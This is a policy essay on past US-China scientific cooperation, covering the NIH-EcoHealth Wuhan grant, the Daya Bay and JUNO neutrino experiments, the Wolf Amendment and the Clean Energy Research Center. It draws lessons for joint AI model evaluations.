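The total number of CDC staff in China can be misleading, because many of them were Chinese nationals. Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, found that Joe Biden had exaggerated the fall in total staff, but that the CDC no longer had any American staff in China whose job was to counter a threat like the new coronavirus.

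Bao-Ping Zhu, who held Quick's post from 2007 to 2011, said in a Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times (2020) that if someone had been there, health officials and governments "could have moved much faster". Zhu knew what the job made possible, but nobody can test what a resident adviser would have learned in December 2019. Quick could have passed on only what her Chinese colleagues knew and felt free to tell her.

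The early warnings about COVID-19 were uneven. Authorities in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and a team in Shanghai made the genome of the virus public on 11 January 2020. Scientists abroad started designing tests and vaccines within days. But a genome does not show how easily a virus passes between people. Finding that out takes field investigators, and Chinese officials did not publicly confirm transmission between people until 20 January. The Trump administration had ended the job of an American expert working in China, and it later criticised China for keeping American experts out.

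An official channel for warnings, such as the one the two governments agreed on in September 2026 for AI incidents, also depends on someone who knows what has happened and is allowed to report it.

### The grant that reached Wuhan

In May 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved a five-year grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit led by Peter Daszak, for research on how coronaviruses spread from bats to people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The grant had reached about $3.7 million by 2020, and Fox News put the Wuhan institute's share at $600,000.

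NIH had no direct relationship with the institute. Under American rules, a grant recipient supervises any partner it pays, and NIH supervises the recipient, mostly by reading its reports. Auditors from the Office of Inspector General at Health and Human Services (HHS), the department that oversees NIH, later examined how this supervision had worked and published their findings in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023).

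In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. In May 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether its plans fell under the pause. EcoHealth planned to make chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different coronaviruses. It replied that these viruses were very unlikely to cause disease, and offered to stop and inform NIH if any grew much better than expected.

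NIH decided that the pause did not apply, but made the offer a condition of the grant. If a chimeric virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send NIH the data.

This was quite a sensible safety rule, since it set a number in advance and the researchers had suggested the idea themselves. But NIH applied it carelessly. It mistakenly left the condition out of the award notice it issued in May 2017. When NIH restored the condition in June 2018, it required EcoHealth to notify the agency "immediately" and said that further work might need a review, but it no longer required EcoHealth to stop. The auditors found no evidence that NIH had ever clearly explained how or how soon to give such notice.

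EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year was due in September 2019 and arrived in August 2021. NIH's procedures called for a reminder within 30 days, but the agency waited nearly two years to send one. EcoHealth said that the online system had locked it out. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which sets out the case against EcoHealth, cites an analysis of the system's logs that found no lockout and showed that EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days in that period.

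The late report included an experiment in which, by NIH's reading, a virus had grown by more than the limit. EcoHealth replied that it had already described this experiment in its fourth-year report. NIH's experts compared the two descriptions and thought they probably covered different experiments. They told the auditors that they did not believe either experiment was connected with the virus that caused COVID-19. Finding out whether there had been one experiment or two required checking the original notes.

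### The missing notebooks

On 5 November 2021 NIH asked EcoHealth for the dated notebook entries and electronic files behind both results. EcoHealth had no copies and forwarded the letter to Wuhan. NIH asked again in January 2022, and EcoHealth replied that it had heard nothing. Daszak had telephoned Shi Zhengli, his collaborator at the institute, who assured him that the experiments were the same. A House committee found that Daszak had passed on NIH's request but never explicitly asked for the notebooks himself.

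NIH had by then given up most of its influence. In April 2020, while it looked into allegations that the virus had come from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, it ordered EcoHealth to stop paying the institute. Five days later it ended the whole grant "for convenience", a reason the regulations do not allow, and failed to tell EcoHealth how to appeal. In July it reinstated the grant and suspended it in the same letter. Before NIH would lift the suspension, EcoHealth had to arrange for outside inspectors to examine the institute and its records and find out whether staff had possessed the virus before December 2019.

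A New York charity had no power to arrange such an inspection. The institute had received no NIH money since July 2020, according to WISH-TV's *Biden administration suspends funding for Wuhan virology lab*. It therefore had little to gain by handing over the notebooks when NIH first asked for them 16 months later.

Official accounts disagree about whether EcoHealth had a contractual right to the notebooks. When NIH ended the institute's part of the grant in August 2022, it said the agreement lacked the required clause on access to records. The HHS Office of Inspector General reported five months later that EcoHealth's agreements with its partners did allow it to examine their records. The clause probably made little difference, since the auditors found that the institute had cooperated for several years and stopped after the outbreak, as part of China's wider refusal to cooperate with outside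 investigators.

Personal contact did not help either. EcoHealth's staff met their Wuhan colleagues in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019, and travelled to the city at least once a year. They could have asked for copies of the notebooks on any of those trips, when a request would have seemed routine.

HHS suspended the institute from American funding in July 2023. The institute did not contest this, and in September HHS barred it for ten years. HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024. EcoHealth's board dismissed Daszak in January 2025 and offered HHS an independent monitor, stricter contracts and an end to its work on recombinant viruses, which are made by combining genetic material. HHS judged that the changes had come too late to be sincere. On 17 January it barred both EcoHealth and Daszak for five years, as the House Oversight Committee announced in *HHS Formally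 Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025), but it did not obtain the notebooks through any of these penalties.

### Who held the data

The folic acid team collected its data to publish it. Researchers from both countries worked on the evaluation and co-authored the results, so neither side had to ask the other for evidence later. In the Wuhan project, EcoHealth sent NIH summaries of experiments, but only the Wuhan institute held the original records. NIH discovered how much it depended on those records when it first had reason to doubt a summary.

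The two requests also differed in how much an honest answer could harm the organisations involved. The campaign existed because Hebei had a high rate of birth defects, which nobody had caused by breaking a rule. The notebooks might have shown that the institute had exceeded a safety limit, that EcoHealth had failed to report it and that NIH had failed to notice. By late 2021 any records from Wuhan had also become evidence in a political dispute about the origin of the pandemic, whatever they contained.

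The comparison is a little unfair to the Wuhan project, because no government demanded the folic acid team's records during a crisis. Perhaps China would have refused to hand those over too, but the American researchers would already have had their results.

Partners in a joint AI evaluation could avoid the problem by recording every test as they run it and giving each team a copy the same day. This is easier with computer logs than with paper notebooks in a foreign laboratory. They would still have to decide in advance how to handle a bad result. If they agree to stop when a model does much better than expected at designing a cyberattack, they need to set the score that triggers a halt, the number of hours allowed for reporting it and who can order the halt. Otherwise they will argue about these things after an embarrassing result has come in.

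### Rules after Wuhan

In May 2023 NIH announced that foreign partners would have to hand over copies of all laboratory notebooks and data behind their reported results. The copies would be due at least every three months, according to *New NIH Data Requirement for Foreign Subrecipients* (2023), a Washington University notice to its researchers. COGR (2023), an association of American research institutions, opposed this requirement but supported the rest of NIH's new guidance.

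NIH softened the requirement. From January 2024, foreign partners had to give the main recipient access to copies at least once a year, when the progress report was due, as Fogarty International Center's *NIH updates policy on foreign subaward and consortium written agreements* (2023) explains. Under such a rule, EcoHealth could have seen the fourth-year notebooks in 2018 and the fifth-year ones by September 2019, before COVID-19 was identified. The rule adds paperwork to many harmless projects, but a partner who shares records every year has less reason to take a request for them as an accusation.

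The rule would only have helped if NIH had enforced it, and NIH's supervision was weak outside China too. The Washington Times (2023) reported that a later audit found NIH had not received 81 of 109 required annual audit reports from foreign grant recipients.

The US government went much further on 28 July 2026, when it released a policy that prohibits federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research (HHS, *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research*, 2026). The prohibition also covers research in or involving "countries of concern" (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). China is one of them under the executive order behind the policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

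The definition in *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), from ASPR, the American office for health emergencies, refers to life sciences research conducted in such a country, not just work on dangerous viruses. Read literally, it would also rule out federal money for another folic acid study in Hebei.

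## Neutrino physics and spaceflight under different laws

In April 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from cooperating with China. That August, American and Chinese physicists started an experiment they had built together beside a nuclear power station near Hong Kong. The physicists made a discovery within months, while the two countries' space agencies have since exchanged little more than collision warnings. The ban doesn't explain the whole difference, because American participation in Chinese neutrino research later shrank to a single university without any act of Congress requiring it.

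### Who paid for Daya Bay

Neutrinos are extremely light particles that pass through almost everything. They come in three types and change from one to another as they travel, which physicists call oscillation. By the early 2000s physicists had measured most of the quantities that govern these changes, but for one of them, an angle called theta-13, they had only an upper limit. They needed its size to plan later experiments, which might help explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter.

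Nuclear reactors emit vast numbers of antineutrinos, the antimatter counterparts of neutrinos. Kam-Biu Luk, a Berkeley physicist originally from Hong Kong, looked for a suitable reactor in several countries before he chose Daya Bay, as Xin recounts in *How the Daya Bay experiment helped China build a neutrino legacy* (2021). Its reactors were powerful, and nearby hills would shield the detectors from cosmic rays. In late 2003 Luk approached the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing, which had few neutrino researchers.

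China paid for all the tunnels and buildings and about half the detectors. The United States supplied roughly the other half, and partners such as Russia and the Czech Republic made smaller contributions, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *The Daya Bay Reactor Neutrino Experiment* (2012). The US Department of Energy's *The Office of Science's Daya Bay Reactor Neutrino Detector Project* (2013) lists the cost of the American part as $35.5 million. Luk told the American Physical Society that building everything in the United States would have cost around $100 million. Wang Yifang, who led the Chinese side, said he would have struggled to raise the whole sum in China.

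The Beijing institute signed memoranda with two American national laboratories, which acted for the Department of Energy. The memoranda set out what each side would pay and which detector parts it would supply. The members wrote by-laws on membership and publication. Every member institution received the data, so the Americans did not have to ask Beijing for records afterwards, whereas NIH later had to ask Wuhan for them in its own case.

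The company that ran the reactors helped pay for the experiment and gave the physicists figures on each reactor's power and fuel, which they needed to predict how many antineutrinos would arrive. An AI evaluation would similarly depend on the companies that own the models.

### Counting antineutrinos near and far

Each detector held 20 tonnes of a liquid that glows when a particle disturbs it. An antineutrino that strikes a proton in the liquid produces a positron and a neutron. The positron causes a flash at once. A fraction of a millisecond later, a gadolinium atom captures the neutron, causing a second flash. Few other events produce this pair of flashes.

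The detectors responded only to electron antineutrinos, the type that reactors emit. If some changed into another type on the way, they would seem to vanish. For short distances, An, Bai and colleagues (2012), in *Observation of electron-antineutrino disappearance at Daya Bay*, give the share that survives as approximately:

share surviving = 1 − sin²(2θ₁₃) × sin²(1.267 × Δm² × L / E)

Here L is the distance in metres, E is the energy in millions of electronvolts, and Δm² is a difference between squared neutrino masses, about 0.00232 in the matching units. The first sine sets the largest share of antineutrinos that can vanish, and the second sets how that share rises and falls with distance. At the team's value of theta-13, an antineutrino with a typical energy of 4 million electronvolts has about a 1 per cent chance of vanishing after 470 metres and an 8 per cent chance after 1,648 metres.

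Physicists could predict a reactor's antineutrino output only to within about 3 per cent, which is too imprecise to measure such a small loss well. The team therefore put some detectors near the reactors and others far away, and used the near counts to predict the far ones. Errors in the assumed reactor output then largely cancelled out. The detectors also had to be as alike as possible, so the team assembled them in pairs and filled them all in the same underground hall.

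The first result used 55 days of data from six detectors, three near and three far. The near detectors recorded 80,376 candidate antineutrinos and the far ones 10,416, which was 6 per cent fewer than expected from the near counts. From this An and colleagues calculated that sin²(2θ₁₃) was 0.092, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.016 and a systematic one of 0.005. The result was 5.2 standard deviations from zero, which would happen by chance less than once in a million experiments if θ₁₃ were zero.

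The collaboration announced this in March 2012. French and South Korean experiments were attempting the same measurement on similar schedules, and the South Korean team confirmed the result within weeks, so physicists would soon have known the answer without Daya Bay. The joint project gave them the answer a little sooner and much more precisely. By the time it closed in December 2020, it had reduced the uncertainty to 3.4 per cent, and Xin reports that nobody expected another experiment to improve on that for 20 years.

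### Hidden numbers and separate analyses

A scientist who expects a certain answer may keep searching for mistakes while the result looks wrong and stop once it looks right. Blind analysis guards against this by hiding some of the numbers needed for the final calculation until the team has settled its methods.

At Daya Bay, the hidden numbers were the distances between reactors and detectors, the power history of each reactor and the mass of liquid in each detector. The physicists could count flashes and work out rules for rejecting false ones, but they couldn't calculate exactly how many antineutrinos should have arrived. This made it hard for them to pick rules that would give a value of theta-13 they liked. The blinding was incomplete, and Xin reports that they found a hint of the effect in data from the first few days.

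The team also ran a separate analysis that used different methods to measure energy and remove the effects of cosmic rays. The two selections of antineutrinos agreed within statistical error, so the result is unlikely to have come from one group's software or choices. A fault in the detectors could still have affected both analyses, because they started from the same data. Both precautions would also suit tests of AI models, and partners who distrust each other could let each country run its own analysis.

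### One American university in JUNO

China's next neutrino experiment, the Jiangmen Underground Neutrino Observatory (JUNO), detects neutrinos with a sphere of 20,000 tonnes of liquid about 50 kilometres from two nuclear power plants. It was built mainly to find out which of the three neutrino masses is the largest. It cost about $350 million and involves more than 700 scientists from 17 countries, according to Physics Today's *Next-generation underground neutrino detector in China up and running* (2025).

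JUNO started taking data in August 2025. *First measurement of reactor neutrino oscillations at JUNO* (Abusleme, Adam and colleagues, 2025) uses 59 days of data to measure two of the quantities behind oscillation 1.6 times more precisely than all earlier experiments combined. The team also used blind analysis, and three groups checked the result independently. *Nature* published it in June 2026 (Xinhua, *China's JUNO team releases first physics result about neutrino in Nature*, 2026).

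Of the 38 institutions on Daya Bay's first paper, 16 were American. JUNO's first physics paper lists 84 affiliations, including two British and one American, the University of California, Irvine. UC Irvine is the only US institution with full membership in JUNO (Overly, *UC Irvine advances neutrino science in historic JUNO project*, 2025). Its team consists of a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and some students, and the US National Science Foundation pays for their work. The Department of Energy, which had paid for most of the American share of Daya Bay, does not appear among JUNO's funders.

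Wang blames the department. In The Star's *Race to decode neutrinos* (2024), he said it told its laboratories around 2018 or 2019 not to cooperate with China. This is only the Chinese account. The department was also funding a competitor, the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment, and may have been reluctant to pay for two experiments on the same question about neutrino masses.

Daya Bay had helped create this competition. China's neutrino researchers grew from a handful to about 100 during the project. They used a Daya Bay detector to develop JUNO's liquid, reused some of the electronics, and still rely on Daya Bay's data to predict what the reactors emit. No one appears to have stolen anything, and both sides had agreed to share the data. But a partner that helps build a joint AI testing team should expect to train future competitors.

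Even Irvine's small role is now in doubt. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation decided to replace case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with restricted Chinese institutions and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). JUNO's members include Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which the Pentagon added to its own list that month, and a university run by the Chinese military. If the ban covers either university, Irvine may have to find other funding or leave JUNO.

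### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote NASA's budget. The restriction named after him is a clause in NASA's annual funding law, so Congress has to keep renewing it. The recent version bars NASA from spending money on any bilateral programme, contract or coordination with China or a Chinese-owned company unless a later law specifically allows it. NASA also can't use its funds to host official Chinese visitors. The same limits on bilateral work apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helps run the 1979 science agreement.

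NASA can obtain an exception if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies that the activity poses no risk of giving China technology or data that matters to national or economic security. It must also certify that the activity won't knowingly involve officials whom the United States has linked directly to human rights violations. NASA must send the certification to the FBI and the congressional appropriations committees at least 30 days before the activity, with the agenda, main participants, place and date.

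The South China Morning Post notes that the ban covers NASA-funded researchers as well as NASA staff. It doesn't cover other agencies, so the Department of Energy could pay for Daya Bay. The ban also applies only to "bilateral" work, so projects with several countries can be allowed.

Supporters of such restrictions point to espionage. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 3 2025 Hearing Transcript* (2025), a speaker accused China of advancing its space programme by cyber theft, forced technology transfers and "deceptive joint ventures". Rockets and missiles use much of the same technology, so espionage is a more serious risk in spaceflight than in neutrino physics, but it is a weaker argument against lending lunar samples to geologists.

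The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would in effect extend the ban to all federal agencies and to scientists who receive federal money, according to the Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* report. The rule is due to take effect in December 2026. About 88 per cent of a sample of 50,000 public comments were negative, although people who object to a rule are more likely to comment. As described, the rule would cover the standards institute that houses the American office for evaluating AI models.

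### Collision warnings

China's first Mars orbiter, Tianwen-1, reached the planet in February 2021, when three American orbiters were already there. The following month NASA confirmed that it had exchanged information with the Chinese space agency to help prevent collisions.

For years, when NASA calculated that one of its satellites might hit a Chinese one, it wrote to China and asked it to leave its satellite where it was while NASA moved its own. On 1 October 2025, China's space agency sent NASA such a warning for the first time and offered to move its own satellite. Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, announced this the next day at a conference in Sydney, as Space.com reported in *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*.

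The exchange of narrow safety data therefore continued despite the ban. A collision warning needs little more than two orbits, a time and a promise about who will move. It reveals nothing about how a satellite works, and both owners lose if the satellites collide. The recipient can also check much of the warning by tracking the objects itself. A government would find it much harder to check a warning about an AI system inside a foreign company.

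But the two sides shared data slowly. According to The Space Review, China sent its first warning about satellites 14 years after the ban began, and Drew said that exchanging data with China had been difficult. The American law can't be the only reason, because it did not stop China from writing to NASA. Each agency still moved its own satellites, so they coordinated but did no joint work.

Operators usually have only days to deal with a possible collision, not the month that certification requires, so NASA can't seek a separate certificate for each warning. It needs either an arrangement cleared in advance or a legal view that these warnings fall outside the ban. A ban on AI cooperation could avoid this problem by including an exception for urgent warnings.

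### The Chang'e-5 samples

In December 2020 the Chinese probe Chang'e-5 brought back 1,731 grams of lunar soil and rock, the first new samples in over 40 years. They came from a region that scientists expected to be unusually young. Researchers estimate the age of a planet's surface by counting its craters, and they calibrate the method with lunar rocks of known age. The planetary scientist Jim Head told Scientific American that if the rocks proved younger than the models suggested, the "whole chronology of the moon needs correcting".

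The Chinese agency invited foreign applications for Chang'e 5 moon samples in 2023. NASA obtained a limited exception to the ban and urged American researchers to apply, as Xin reported in *Nasa urges researchers to reach out for China’s Chang’e 5 moon samples*. By the end of that year, the Chinese agency had received 24 applications from 11 countries and international organisations.

NASA and the Chinese agency then negotiated the terms of a loan but couldn't agree. The exception therefore lapsed for this project, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Stony Brook Researcher Granted Access to Rare Lunar Samples*. In April 2025 China nevertheless selected two American universities, Brown and Stony Brook, among seven institutions in six countries. Timothy Glotch of Stony Brook told the space journalist Leonard David that he could not use NASA money for the work, so his university paid.

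British scientists did not face this obstacle. Space.com reported in *China is sharing priceless moon samples with international partners* that Mahesh Anand of the Open University travelled to China and borrowed 60 milligrams of lunar samples, and that public funding bodies paid for the research outside the United States.

The loan was also one-sided, since congressional restrictions still prevent Chinese researchers from getting NASA's lunar samples (Science, 2025). In June 2024, a Chinese space official called the Wolf Amendment "the source of the obstacle," according to ABC News' *China calls on scientists of all nations to study lunar samples*. But the talks failed even though American officials had granted an exception for Chang'e-5. Neither agency has publicly explained which terms they disagreed on, so it isn't clear how much the law was to blame.

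### What the ban cost

One could argue that the ban did little harm because the two space programmes were already separate. Congress tightened controls on satellite exports after the Cox committee's inquiry into satellite launches, and by 2011 there was little cooperation left to stop. American scientists lost no large joint mission. China has since built its own space station and collected the first samples from the far side of the Moon, as CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) reports.

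This argument covers only projects that already existed. In 2003 China had hardly any neutrino research for Americans to join either, but by 2012 the two countries had measured theta-13 together. Space cooperation might have grown too, though probably less, because much of the technology has military uses.

The ban also reduced the chances of learning about China's programme from the inside, as Hecker and his colleagues had done at Mianyang. CNN reports that Chinese secrecy makes it hard to tell which country is ahead. Nobody can measure how much knowledge was lost or show how much technology the ban kept from China.

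Legal limits on space cooperation between the United States and China will probably cause more problems in the future. Both countries want to build a base on the Moon, and both planned to send robots to its south pole in late 2026, because scientists think there is ice there that could supply water and fuel. With landers and crews working in the same small region, the two countries would need to share their locations and planned landing times.

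## The US-China Clean Energy Research Center

In November 2009, Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced a joint clean energy research centre. Ford, General Electric and Dow Chemical took part, along with universities and government laboratories. Unlike the physicists at Daya Bay, these companies had products and trade secrets to protect. Their experience shows how much knowledge companies will share with foreign competitors when both governments have endorsed the rules. Frontier AI developers would also have to decide how much to share.

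### Three consortia and their money

The centre consisted of three consortia, each with an American and a Chinese team, and had no building of its own. West Virginia University led the American coal team, which worked mainly on capturing carbon dioxide from power stations and storing it underground. The University of Michigan led the American team on vehicles, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California led the one on buildings. Tsinghua University in Beijing took part in all three consortia, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *International Agreements/Collaborations*, a set of slides about the centre and similar projects.

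The two countries planned to spend $150 million over five years in equal shares. Companies and other partners would provide half the total, according to the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *CERC Annual Report 2013–2014*. That left each government to pay roughly $37.5 million.

Each government paid only its own country's researchers, so the Department of Energy never had to supervise a Chinese laboratory through an intermediary, as NIH had tried to do in Wuhan. But it also had no grant to withhold if a Chinese partner did poor work.

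The founding agreement, the *Protocol between the Department of Energy of the United States of America* and its Chinese counterparts, dates from 17 November 2009. It required a written annex for every project that shared costs or might produce an invention. The annex had to cover the technical scope, staff, budget, ownership of results and handling of confidential information. A committee led by the American energy secretary and two Chinese ministers was supposed to review the work every year.

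The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the Center's work in *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016). GAO found that each project followed a ten-point plan with a research objective, a schedule with interim milestones, and a list of what the team would deliver and when. The consortia reported progress every quarter.

It is less clear how many projects were truly joint. Joanna Lewis, a Georgetown University professor who had worked on energy projects with China since graduate school, told a congressional commission in April 2014 that the centre had 88 projects and that almost all were joint. The centre's report for that year mentions 58 joint projects. Lewis and the centre may have counted differently, but if both figures are right, about a third of the projects were not joint.

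### The Technology Management Plan

Under the protocol, a jointly funded project could not begin until the partners had agreed on a Technology Management Plan, a contract about who would own and use the results. The Department of Energy first proposed one framework for all three consortia. The Chinese government preferred to let the researchers and companies negotiate their own plans, which it would approve afterwards. The coal consortium agreed on a plan after months of talks.

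The U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement on The Technology Management Plan* (2011) records that the buildings consortium signed its technology management plan on 22 September 2011 and that the two governments endorsed it the next day. The consortium had agreed on its research programme eight months earlier. AI companies can replace a frontier model in that time, so a joint evaluation would need to settle the terms of such a plan before anyone chooses a model to test.

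Together, the protocol and the plans worked like this:

1. The members of a consortium agree on a plan and both governments endorse it.
2. Each participant keeps its background intellectual property, the know-how and patents it owned before joint work began. It has no duty to share any of this with the other side.
3. Whoever makes a new invention owns it. If researchers from both countries make it together in a jointly funded project, both sides own it. Each side must promptly tell the other about inventions, and either can ask for a delay of up to six months before publication to protect its rights.
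4. If both countries paid for the project, its participants can obtain a commercial licence on favourable terms. The licence is non-exclusive, so the owner can license the invention to others too. If only one country paid, participants from the other country get a licence for research only, and early access to technical reports.
5. If a dispute arises, the institutions involved try to settle it, and then the governments do. If both governments agree, they can send it to an arbitration tribunal that follows United Nations rules.

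Suppose an American company brings its own battery software to a jointly funded project, where its engineers and a team from Tsinghua invent a faster way to charge a battery. The company keeps the software and doesn't have to reveal the code. Both sides own the charging method. If the Tsinghua team had invented the method alone, Tsinghua would own it. The company could get a licence to use it in its cars, but couldn't stop Tsinghua from licensing it to a competitor.

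Some of these protections were weaker than they looked. GAO describes only a duty to negotiate commercial licences in good faith, although the department's slides call them "guaranteed", and negotiations can fail over price. The protocol also let a government refuse arbitration if it expected to lose, although Lewis (2014), in *Hearing on U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation*, presented arbitration as the next step when the parties could not settle a dispute. No dispute ever went to arbitration, so nobody knows how well the procedure would have worked.

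Chinese law had long conflicted with the 1979 agreement over improvements, and American patent officials thought this might affect the centre too. The Department of Energy replied that its negotiators had dealt with such differences when they drafted the protocol.

Under another rule, if only one country's law protected an invention, that country's side received all the rights to use and license it worldwide, unless the governments agreed otherwise. If an AI project copied this rule, one side could gain control of a jointly made dataset just because its law protects datasets and the other country's doesn't.

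### What the auditors counted

GAO began its audit after the congressional commission complained in 2014 that the public could not see clearly what clean energy cooperation with China had achieved. It reported these results for the centre's first five years of research:

| Measure, 2011 to 2015 | Result |
|---|---|
| Researchers supported in both countries (estimate) | 1,124 |
| Significant research results | 44 |
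| Invention disclosures | 13 |
| Patent applications | 26 |
| Products launched | 15 |
| Joint conferences, workshops and other meetings (estimate) | 248 |
| Major diplomatic outcomes attributed partly to the centre | 7 |

The Department of Energy had 19 key measures for the centre but no targets for any of them. Its officials explained that the programme was new and that it is hard to know what research will achieve before it starts. That is a reasonable excuse for the first year or two, but less so for all five. Without targets, GAO could not say whether 15 products was good or poor. The department agreed to set targets for the second phase.

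The totals also don't show what the partners achieved by working together. Dow, for example, developed a spray that seals the gaps around windows four times faster than the usual adhesive strips. The centre helped Dow demonstrate it at a research academy in Beijing. This was useful to a company that wanted Chinese customers, but Dow might have invented the spray without the centre.

Cooperation made a clearer difference to the work on carbon capture. Researchers took data from a Chinese power station already capturing carbon dioxide and used them to model the same system at an American one, which the centre's report names as Duke Energy's Gibson station in Indiana. They found that the system there might cost significantly less than earlier estimates suggested. This finding comes from a computer model rather than a working plant, but the Americans would have found it hard to get the data for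 it at home.

Some American and Chinese members of the vehicles consortium agreed to exchange battery test data, which saved months of testing, according to the consortium's representatives. To find out how long a battery lasts, engineers have to discharge it repeatedly under different conditions, which can take months or years. Test data show how a battery performs but not necessarily how to make it. AI companies could probably exchange some evaluation results on similar terms, without giving each other access to their models.

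The buildings consortium also developed a faster way to test how well white roof coatings, which keep buildings cool by reflecting sunlight, hold up outdoors. Ageing the samples artificially cut the test from three years to three days. The centre reports that the consortium helped bring about 13 new building codes and standards, though it does not show how many of these China or the United States would have adopted anyway.

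### Why companies held back

GAO asked 12 participating organisations about intellectual property, and none reported a serious problem with the department's approach. Eight found the Technology Management Plan helpful, while the others had noticed no effect or had not needed to use it. In one case, a Chinese company wanted an exclusive licence, but the American owner wanted to be free to license other Chinese companies. The owner said the plan helped it get its way diplomatically.

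Yet American participants shared background intellectual property with Chinese organisations in only 3 of more than 80 projects. All seven companies that discussed the subject with GAO had their own ways of protecting their intellectual property, and several thought it risky to share it with any potential competitor. Three also had worries specific to China, such as whether its courts would protect them. Distrust of China was therefore only part of the problem, and American AI companies might be almost as reluctant to share with each other.

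Willingness to share intellectual property also varied by industry. Participants in the coal consortium had shared it or might be willing to. Two in the buildings consortium thought they could demonstrate their products without sharing any, for instance by using technology that protects software from copying. The two vehicle companies said they would not share any in joint research of this kind. GAO spoke to too few organisations to prove a pattern, but commercial rivalry is a plausible explanation for the differences. Frontier AI companies compete at least as fiercely as carmakers and would probably be no more willing to share.

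*Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration* (Lewis, 2014) found that the centre had generated new intellectual property, but that Americans and Chinese had created very little of it together. Many participants said the plan had eased their concerns, though few had tested whether they could enforce it. Lewis wrote when the research was only about three years old, so more joint inventions may have followed. But GAO's figure on background intellectual property, from a survey completed in December 2015, suggests that companies had not become much more open by then.

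Part of the difficulty was scientists' lack of legal training. Lewis told the commission that researchers without it tend to avoid negotiating over ownership unless they are confident their institution will support them, even if they lose a valuable collaboration as a result. The department tried to help with five workshops, a guide and a group of legal experts who answered questions for free. An AI project might do better to give each team a lawyer who knows the plan and can answer questions within a day or two.

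The companies wanted to share little, but Lewis reported that almost all the American ones mentioned the chance to demonstrate their technology as a reason for joining. Government backing made it easier to get approval for demonstration projects, and many companies invested far more of their own money than they received in public support. An AI developer with no prospect of selling its models in China would lack this motive and would need another, such as access to better tests or early warning of a dangerous flaw.

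### The survey of the coal consortium

The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation in Washington, examined the coal consortium's first five years in *U.S.-China Clean Energy Collaboration*. It surveyed leaders and researchers about why they had joined and how well the consortium worked. It concluded that administrative, organisational and technical differences between the countries made effective cooperation difficult.

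It recommended pooling resources for joint research, improving communication at every level, involving companies at every stage, and focusing the consortium more on demonstrating carbon capture. This advice suggests that good rules on ownership were not enough, even in a field where companies were relatively willing to share. Two teams with separate budgets and managers can each carry out their part of a plan without doing much research together.

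The World Resources Institute also concluded that the centre had helped the two countries build mutual trust on climate change. However, its announcement from the start of the programme, *US and China Sign Agreement to Advance Clean Energy Research Center (CERC)*, described the institute as a member of the centre, working on coal and carbon capture. Its praise is therefore less persuasive than its criticisms.

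### The climate announcement of 2014

In November 2014 Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced US targets for reducing greenhouse gas emissions and China's intention for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. American officials told GAO that trust built through joint work had helped make the announcement possible, and that the announcement helped bring about the Paris Agreement of December 2015. If they were right, the centre achieved much more than its patents and products.

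There is some reason to believe the officials. The centre gave the American energy secretary and Chinese ministers a practical subject to discuss at regular meetings, and its researchers were studying the cost of reducing emissions. But GAO reported the officials' claim without testing it. The officials were also judging their own work, since they used "major diplomatic outcomes" as one measure of the centre's success.

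They credited both the research centre and the Climate Change Working Group, which the State Department had run with China since 2013 and which reported each year to the two countries' climate envoys. The working group dealt directly with climate policy, so it probably influenced the announcement more than the research centre, whose members studied batteries and window seals.

The climate talks may also have helped the centre. Presidents who wanted a climate agreement had good reason to support a visible joint project, and they extended the centre in the same announcement. The two countries would probably have made some climate announcement without it. The centre may have made the talks a little easier, but no one has shown how much. The technical results of a joint AI project should therefore be enough to justify its cost, without counting any diplomatic benefit.

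### The second phase and the end

The announcement extended the centre's work to 2020 and added research on the links between energy and water, according to *China-US Clean Energy Research Center (CERC)*, a page from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. The governments also added a group on trucks. The two sides now negotiated faster, or at least in a better order. The new water consortium signed its research programme and its Technology Management Plan on the same day, 1 July 2016, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement on The Technology Management Plan* for that consortium shows. So did the vehicles consortium, which Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, now led on the American side.

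Senior officials in both countries wanted more of the research to reach the market, so they planned more demonstrations. This made the old problem harder. One of the centre's legal experts told GAO that companies have more to lose as a technology approaches the market, because they have invested more in it. The buildings consortium continued with subjects such as 3D-printed façades and cleaner indoor air. Its researchers won awards for their technology in 2016 and 2020, according to the consortium's own overview, CERC-BEE (2021).

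After Donald Trump took office in January 2017, the number of new American agreements with China on climate and energy fell from a record high to zero, as Lewis explained in *Diverse Approaches to Clean Energy Cooperation With China* (U.S.-China Nexus Podcast, 2023). The centre still continued throughout his first term, though with less government attention. The five-year research programmes that the partners had signed six months before his inauguration probably helped, because officials could continue them without negotiating anything new.

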